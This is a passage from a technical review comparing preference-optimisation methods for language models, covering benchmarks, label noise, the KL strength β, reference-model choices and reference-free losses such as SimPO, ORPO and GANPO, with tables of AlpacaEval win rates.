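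In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave each method the same search budget rather than fixing the settings. They trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models on summarising Reddit posts and on dialogue, trying three values for each of three hyperparameters. A 7-billion-parameter model judged 200 responses from each method's best run against the starting model's.

| Method | Win rate, summaries (%) | Win rate, dialogue (%) |
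|---|---|---|
| DPO | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | 69 | 51 |
| KTO | 57 | 59 |

KTO trails DPO by at least 10 points on both tasks, a gap of at least two standard errors. It is well behind IPO on summaries but somewhat ahead on dialogue, where IPO hardly improved on the starting model. Spangher and colleagues nevertheless list IPO among the methods that performed consistently well. They estimate that their judge was right about 70 per cent of the time, so small differences are weak evidence.

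The comparison favours DPO because the version tested was online and collected new preferences during training, so DPO's lead over KTO may come from fresh data rather than the loss. The hyperparameter search also left out KTO's two weights. The third hyperparameter it covered was a starting value for the KL estimate, which plays a small part in the published method.

The regularisation weights are another reason not to treat these as results for the standard losses. The best DPO run on summaries and the best IPO run on dialogue both had a weight of zero. With β = 0, the published DPO loss has no gradient and the published IPO loss has an infinite target, so the weight that Spangher and colleagues varied cannot have been β. All their methods shared a separate coefficient on a KL term in the reward, which DPO, IPO and KTO do not normally have.

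DRO, which learns a baseline for each prompt, beat KTO in its own paper. In this benchmark, it won 61 per cent of comparisons on summaries and 58 per cent on dialogue, about the same as KTO.

### Noisy labels

The evidence on whether label noise favours KTO over DPO is incomplete. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) flipped 10 to 30 per cent of the labels in a preference dataset and found that DPO's quality fell steadily as the share of flipped labels rose. But they compared DPO only with other versions of DPO, so their results do not show whether KTO's quality would have fallen more slowly.

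Results from a method that reweights labels suggest that ignoring suspicious labels, as KTO does, may not be the best response to noise. The method gives each comparison a reliability weight between 0 and 1, which it estimates while training the policy. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, one half ignores it, and 0 reverses it. KTO can reduce a wrong label's influence almost to zero, but it cannot reverse the label. With these weights, the win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels grew, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO on the original labels.

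Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any method can find the errors. Suppose that a label is as likely to be flipped as not, and that the true reward gap between the two responses is known to be d. The best possible guess about whether the label is flipped is still wrong with probability

1/(1 + e^|d|),

which is 27 per cent for a gap of 1 and 5 per cent for a gap of 3. When two responses are close in quality, a mistake looks just like an honest minority vote. KTO faces the same limit on split pairs, so whatever protection it offers must come mainly from pairs with a clear winner.

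*SeaPO* (2025) did train both DPO and KTO on noisy data, but with a different kind of noise. For some pairs, it picked the rejected response at random from the remaining answers in the dataset, so both responses could be correct. DPO's results were slightly unstable on the original data, while KTO improved a little. When *SeaPO* replaced the rejected responses with ones containing deliberate errors, DPO gained almost 4 points, and KTO again did better than DPO. This supports the claim that KTO is less sensitive to poor pairs, which is mildly surprising because splitting a pair of correct answers labels one of them as undesirable.

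*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for noisy labels. It also describes IPO as robust to them, on the grounds that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. The second claim is wrong as stated, because DPO's gradient limits the influence of a single pair, while IPO's does not.

### Ratings from users

The case for KTO rests largely on a kind of data that these experiments did not use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to choose KTO for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings collected at scale from a product, especially when one label is much more common, such as 90 per cent good and 10 per cent bad. This advice is sensible in one respect, since DPO and IPO cannot use such ratings until pairs are found or constructed. But the guide does not support it with results from a deployed model, and Ethayarajh and colleagues list evaluation in real-world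 settings as future work.

The closest controlled evidence is less encouraging. In the experiments by Jung and colleagues described above, when good and bad ratings came mostly from different tasks, KTO could make the model worse at the tasks with most of the bad ratings. The 2024 tests could not detect this failure because they randomly discarded responses from a balanced preference dataset. A developer with real user ratings would therefore learn more from checking whether the good and bad ratings come from similar prompts than from KTO's average lead over DPO on public benchmarks.

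## How strong the penalty should be, and which reference model to use

Comparisons of DPO, IPO and KTO depend heavily on β and on the reference model. Researchers commonly set β to 0.1 and use the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference, but neither choice follows from the theory behind the methods. They have also tried smaller values of β, values that vary from pair to pair, reference models that change during training, and no reference model.

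### What β does in each method

Halving β doubles the target margin in IPO. It does the same in DPO when the labels for a pair are mixed, but when they all agree, it changes only how fast the margin grows. KTO has no target margin, and halving β there doubles the distance from the reference point at which a rating loses a given share of its influence.

At any given β, IPO's target margin is several times smaller than DPO's, so the same β restrains IPO much more. Tuning confirms this. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tuned β separately for each method on Pythia models and chose 0.05 for DPO and KTO and 0.01 for IPO. The fivefold difference between DPO and IPO is close to the fourfold one that their losses imply when raters are almost evenly split.

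### The best β for DPO

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) tested whether the usual value of β suits DPO. They started from the fine-tuned models behind Zephyr and Tulu 2, two open chat models from 2023 whose developers had both used β = 0.1. They trained each on about 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs for up to three passes and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response the higher probability.

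| β | Mistral 7B score | Mistral 7B accuracy (%) | Tulu 2 7B score | Tulu 2 7B accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 49.5 | 9.4 | 46.2 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 51.3 | 10.0 | 48.3 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 54.4 | 10.5 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 16.3 | 60.5 | 7.9 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | 70.4 | Degenerate text | 68.0 |

The best β was 0.02 for Tulu 2 and 0.01 for the other model, and halving it made both clearly worse. Tulu 2 fell below its starting score at 0.01 and broke down completely at 0.005. Accuracy kept rising as β fell, so a developer who chose β by accuracy would have picked the worst setting.

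The evidence that scores fall when β is below its best value is stronger than the evidence for what that value is. Gorbatovski and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.8 points for similar scores on this test, so Mistral's gain from lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 is about two standard errors, and Tulu 2's gain at 0.02 is about one standard error. The best value also depends on the data. In the experiment with self-judged labels described earlier, β = 5 worked best.

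To investigate the collapse, Liu and colleagues compared each token's average log-probability under the trained model and the reference model. Most tokens changed little, but a small group changed a great deal, and this group grew as β fell. Among the frequent tokens, the end-of-sequence token, which finishes a response, had the largest drop in log-probability. The drop was larger at smaller β, and the responses became longer.

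DPO's loss depends on the total log-probability of a response, so it does not limit how much any single token's log-probability can change. A margin of 20 nats could come from changes of 0.1 nats in each of 200 tokens, or of 10 nats in each of two. A model whose end-of-sequence token has lost 10 nats will rarely stop writing. Liu and colleagues offer these extreme changes as a partial explanation for the collapse. Their evidence is a correlation across values of β, but the explanation fits the way the model failed.

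### A different β for each pair

Using a single β makes the penalty equally strong for every preference pair. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts β for each pair. The adjustment depends on how the policy's log-odds between the two responses would change if training had used a slightly different β. Training a model at every value would be impractical, so ε-DPO estimates the change from the policy and reference model already in use.

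The estimate relies on the closed form for the optimal policy. Lowering β moves the optimum further from the reference model in the same direction, so a policy trained at a lower β should resemble an extrapolation of the current one. At each training step, ε-DPO does the following:

1. It computes the logits of the policy, f, and of the reference model, f_ref, at every token of both responses.
2. It estimates the policy for the smaller value β/(1 + ε) from the logits (1 + ε)f − εf_ref, and the policy for the larger value β/(1 − ε) from (1 − ε)f + εf_ref.
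3. It computes the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one under both estimates and under the current policy.
4. If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, it uses the smaller β for this pair. If they rise steadily as β grows, it uses the larger one. Otherwise it keeps the current β.
5. It updates the policy with the DPO loss, then sets β for the next step to the average of the values used in the batch.

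For a small ε, the rule has a simple form. Let K(y) be the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, added up over the positions in response y. Differentiating the estimated log-odds with respect to ε shows that the method lowers β when

h > K(y_w) − K(y_l),

and raises it when the inequality is reversed. If the two sums are similar, β falls for pairs with a positive margin and rises for pairs with a negative one. This agrees with the finding by Lee and colleagues that the pairs for which the rule raises β have smaller margins on average.

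Raising β for a pair that the policy gets wrong initially makes DPO push harder on that pair, even though it might seem to hold the policy back. The strength of the push is β · σ(−βh), where h is the margin. For a margin of −10 nats, raising β from 0.1 to 0.11 makes the push 13 per cent stronger. For a margin of +10 nats, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.091 makes it 3 per cent weaker. At these values, ε-DPO mostly shifts weight towards pairs that the policy has not yet learned. An earlier method, β-DPO, does roughly the reverse. It adjusts β for a whole batch at a time and raises it when margins are large.

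ε-DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 40.3 for DPO and 43.4 for β-DPO. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, it raised the rate from 26.8 to 35.6. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems, the Mistral model gained only 0.9 points. Lee and colleagues took the DPO and β-DPO results from other papers, so differences in training may account for part of the gains.

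A comparison of DPO and ε-DPO on quality and KL divergence used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and Anthropic's dialogue dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Each method was trained at four values of β between 0.01 and 0.5, and a small ranking model judged the responses. ε-DPO's best win rate was higher than DPO's. Comparing best win rates is more informative than comparing the methods at equal β, because ε-DPO changes β as it trains.

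### A stronger model as the reference

The DPO loss doesn't require the reference model to be the policy's starting point. Liu and colleagues tried two more capable models as the reference instead, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which scored 20.6 and 34.4 on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the best score across values of β.

| Model in training | Its own starting version as reference | Mistral v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
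|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tulu 2 7B | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family (Tulu 2 is based on Llama 2). Llama 3 helped Tulu 2 even though the two models use different tokenizers, which DPO allows because it needs only the total log-probability of each response. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference has to resemble the model being trained, but two models and two references are weak evidence for a general rule.

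Part of the improvement may come from imitating the stronger reference model. The best β was 1 in both successful cases, much larger than with the usual reference. With a large β, DPO's target for the policy's log-odds is close to the reference model's log-odds, so training partly copies the reference model's ranking of each pair. Neither trained model scored higher than its reference.

### A reference model that moves

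Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference model during training, in methods they call TR-DPO, TR-IPO and TR-KTO (TR stands for "trust region"). A soft update mixes the policy's parameters θ into the reference model's after every step:

θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref.

A hard update copies the policy into the reference model every τ steps.

Gorbatovski and colleagues developed these updates to reduce over-optimisation. Once DPO's margin on a pair is large, the pair's weight is close to zero and the loss is almost flat. If both responses have become less likely by then, the fall is hard to reverse. A hard update resets every margin to zero and every pair's weight to 0.5.

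On the small tree problem from the over-optimisation experiments, a moving reference reduced the probability that DPO and IPO gave to sequences outside the data. KTO did not over-optimise on this problem even without a moving reference.

If the reference is updated during training, the penalty no longer ties the policy to the original fine-tuned model. With IPO at β = 0.01, the target margin is 50 nats, and every hard update allows another 50. A soft update with α = 0.8 leaves the reference only about a quarter of a step behind the policy on average, so the total drift depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps.

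The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, after supervised fine-tuning and then preference training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Fixed reference | Soft update (α = 0.8) | Hard update (τ = 32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |

The best gains were 9.5 points for DPO, 15.1 for IPO and 2.3 for KTO. When training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead, KTO gained 8.2 points, about as much as IPO and more than DPO, which gained 3.2.

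These gains depend heavily on the baseline. In the 2024 version of the paper by Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, ordinary IPO scored 8.9 on Arena-Hard with the Llama 3 base model, and the best variant of TR-IPO, which uses a moving reference, scored 21.1, a gain of 12.2 points. The 2025 version took its baselines from another paper, in which IPO scored 17.8, so TR-IPO's gain shrank to 3.3 points even though its own score did not change.

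The update settings do not transfer well either. On summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, TR-DPO with α = 0.8 won only 19 per cent of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 75 per cent. With α = 0.6, it won slightly more often than it lost. Hard updates every 64 steps also did much worse than DPO, while updates every 512 steps did slightly better.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared response quality, as scored by GPT-4, at different levels of KL divergence from the original fine-tuned model, using the Pythia model and Anthropic's dialogue data. At low divergence, fixed and moving references gave similar quality. At higher divergence, quality declined sooner with a fixed reference and reached a higher peak with a moving one. In the Gemma experiments of Lee and colleagues, TR-DPO drifted further than either DPO or ε-DPO and did not match ε-DPO's quality at the same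 divergence. A moving reference may therefore make a large drift less harmful, but another method may gain more quality from a small drift.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

The reference model sometimes gives the rejected response the higher probability. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this weakens DPO's training signal. Let Δ be the policy's log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, Δ_ref the reference model's, and h = Δ − Δ_ref the margin. Suppose β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1. The policy still favours the rejected response, but the margin is already 2 nats and the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.12. Yuan and colleagues call this "premature satisfaction".

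At β = 0.1, the same weights occur when the log-odds are −30 and −10, which long responses can easily reach. A better reference model reduces the problem but does not remove it. On UltraFeedback, a reference model that had been through preference training still ranked about 45 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

Their fix, Hybrid-DPO, replaces a negative reference margin with zero:

L = −log σ( β( Δ − max(0, Δ_ref) ) ).

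In the example, the weight becomes σ(1) = 0.73, about six times as large. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss. (Yuan and colleagues abbreviate the method to HyPO, but it is unrelated to the HyPO of Song and colleagues.)

With the same Llama 3 starting model and settings, Hybrid-DPO's responses beat DPO's in 55.9 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. The share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly rose from 55.9 to 60.4 per cent.

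Yuan and colleagues report that their method, which clips the reference margin, achieves an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO across two benchmarks and four models. The method also uses a stronger reference model and adds an extra margin of 10 nats that every pair must exceed. In their ablation on two Llama 3 models, the full method averaged 8.9 points more than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Without the two additions, it averaged 4.7 points more, so clipping accounts for about half of the gain.

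A faded gradient can be appropriate, because the KL penalty is meant to preserve the reference model's strong preferences when the evidence against them is weak. Hybrid-DPO discards those preferences whenever they disagree with the label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this can amplify noise when the label is wrong and the reference model is right.

The reference model may give the preferred response a lower total probability only because that response is longer. Hybrid-DPO then trains the policy to make the longer response more likely than the rejected one, which could encourage long answers. With Mistral-7B-Instruct, the full method's raw win rate was 16.5 points higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate was only 3.8 points higher.

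### Removing the reference model

Dropping the reference model saves memory and avoids the problem of choosing one. Liu and colleagues tested the simplest version, which deletes the reference terms from the DPO loss:

L = −log σ( β log π(y_w|x) − β log π(y_l|x) ).

This loss provably corresponds to maximising reward plus β times the policy's entropy. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which gives every string the same probability. It rewards variety but does not favour fluent text over random tokens.

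On Mistral 7B, this version scored 12.8 on AlpacaEval 2 at its best β, compared with 16.3 for DPO. Its responses were more than twice as long as DPO's and over three and a half times as long as the original model's. The best β was 100, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the stabilising effect of higher entropy. A simpler explanation may be the shape of the loss. At β = 100, a pair's weight is almost zero once the preferred response's log-probability is 0.05 nats higher than the other's, so the pair has little further effect on training soon after the model ranks it correctly.

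Reference-free methods in practical use change more than this. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, introduced, averages the log-probability over the tokens of each response and adds a target margin γ:

L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l|x) − γ ),

where |y| is the number of tokens. Averaging matters because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. Without it, a preferred response that is longer than the rejected one needs inflated token probabilities to come out ahead. Meng and colleagues found that removing the averaging led to longer but worse text.

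The SimPO paper recommends β between 2 and 2.5 and a target margin γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of β are much larger than DPO's, but the scales differ because SimPO divides the log-probability by the response's length. For a response of 200 tokens, β = 2 multiplies the total log-probability by 0.01, which is the same as the best β that Liu and colleagues found for DPO on Mistral.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also averages over tokens, as *RainbowPO* (2024) points out in its survey of these losses. Let p(y) be the exponential of the average log-probability per token. ORPO's loss is

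L = −log p(y_w) − λ log σ( log[ p(y_w)/(1 − p(y_w)) ] − log[ p(y_l)/(1 − p(y_l)) ] ).

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, and λ sets the weight of the comparison.

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Starting model | DPO (%) | ORPO (%) | SimPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 15.1 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
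| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

SimPO's lead over DPO has held up in later work. When Yuan and colleagues ran both methods with their own settings, DPO scored 22.6 on the first of these models, higher than SimPO's original score, but SimPO rose to 27.3. SimPO led DPO by 3 to 6 points on all four of their models. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between anonymous models, a SimPO-trained version of Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 25th, while the original ranked 36th.

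The case for ORPO is weaker. It outperformed the released Zephyr model, but Liu and colleagues' DPO runs scored 16.3 at β = 0.01 and 14.0 at β = 0.1, against a published 14.7 for ORPO in a comparable setting. The choice of β therefore determined which method scored higher.

### What restrains drift without a reference model

SimPO's averaging and target margin do not keep the policy close to its starting point. Suppose the tokens of the preferred response have an average probability of 0.5 and those of the rejected response 0.4. If both averages fall to a tenth of their original values, SimPO's loss does not change, because it depends only on their ratio. ORPO's loss at λ = 1 triples, from 1.2 to 3.6, almost entirely because of its likelihood term. ORPO therefore penalises a shared fall in probability, although its likelihood term still allows some probability to move to new text.

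The margin γ increases the weight of each pair in training. When both responses have the same average log-probability, γ = 1 raises that weight from 0.5 to 0.73. Unlike IPO's target margin, γ doesn't limit how far apart training can push the two responses. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ improved quality at first, then reduced it.

*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports that the method's KL divergence from the starting model is low in practice, even without a KL penalty. The paper attributes this to a small learning rate, a dataset that covers many kinds of task, and the tendency of large language models to learn from new data without forgetting old knowledge. None of these is part of the loss, so a developer who raises the learning rate or trains on narrower data cannot count on the same result.

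Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, note that SimPO's loss, apart from the averaging and the margin, follows from the same entropy-based objective. They tested that objective online, without a fixed dataset, by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They optimised the models against a learned reward model and replaced the usual KL penalty with an entropy bonus averaged over tokens.

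Training with a KL penalty was stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but every model with the entropy bonus over-optimised at that rate, however large the bonus. Lowering the rate to 10⁻⁷ stabilised the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. The 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised even at half that rate and never beat the fine-tuned model it started from.

The bonus itself contributed little. The smallest model did equally well at the lower learning rate without it, and entropy tended to rise in the runs that failed. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so the odd result for the middle model may be due to chance. Their experiments suggest that offline SimPO's stability comes from its fixed data and small updates, since the entropy objective did not reliably keep training stable without those constraints. They do not show that offline SimPO itself is unstable.

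SimPO can also be read as DPO with an imaginary reference model that favours the preferred response by the same amount in every pair. *IRPO* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaces this constant with an estimate for each pair. It trains a classifier to distinguish preferred from rejected responses and uses the classifier's log-odds to set the margin, so pairs that are easy to tell apart must reach a larger margin. This removes the need to tune γ but requires training a second model. With averaging over tokens, IRPO scored 41.3 on Llama 3 8B Instruct, between DPO's 39.0 and SimPO's 43.5. On the Mistral base model, it scored 17.8, between DPO's 15.1 and SimPO's 21.8.

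### Regularising hidden representations

KL divergence compares the probabilities of exact strings of tokens, so it can be large for two policies that express the same content in different words. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GANPO, which adds a penalty to an existing loss such as DPO or SimPO. The penalty is on the difference between the policy's and the reference model's hidden representations, the lists of numbers in the final layer that the model turns into token probabilities.

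These representations have no known probability formula, so GANPO cannot compute a KL divergence between them. Instead, it trains the policy against a second network, the discriminator, as in generative adversarial networks. The discriminator learns to tell the policy's representations from the reference model's, and the policy learns to make them harder to tell apart. GANPO uses one discriminator for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. Each also learns to separate good representations from bad.

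The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Model | DPO | DPO with GANPO | SimPO | SimPO with GANPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.8 | 29.7 | 36.0 | 36.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.3 | 33.9 | 48.3 | 50.5 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.7 and 2.2 points, with almost no change in response length. The benefit was clearer when Jiang and colleagues sampled text at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely tokens more common. On a test of following precise instructions, the DPO model's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, while the GANPO model's accuracy fell less.

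Closeness in representation space may not be the main cause of the gain. A simpler penalty on the squared distance between representations reduced the Gemma model's score to 27.0, slightly below plain DPO. Only a discriminator built as a transformer improved the score. Some of the gain may therefore come from the discriminators' comparison of good and bad responses.

Like DPO and IPO, GANPO computes its penalty only on the responses in the dataset. Adding it to SimPO brings back the frozen reference model that SimPO removed.
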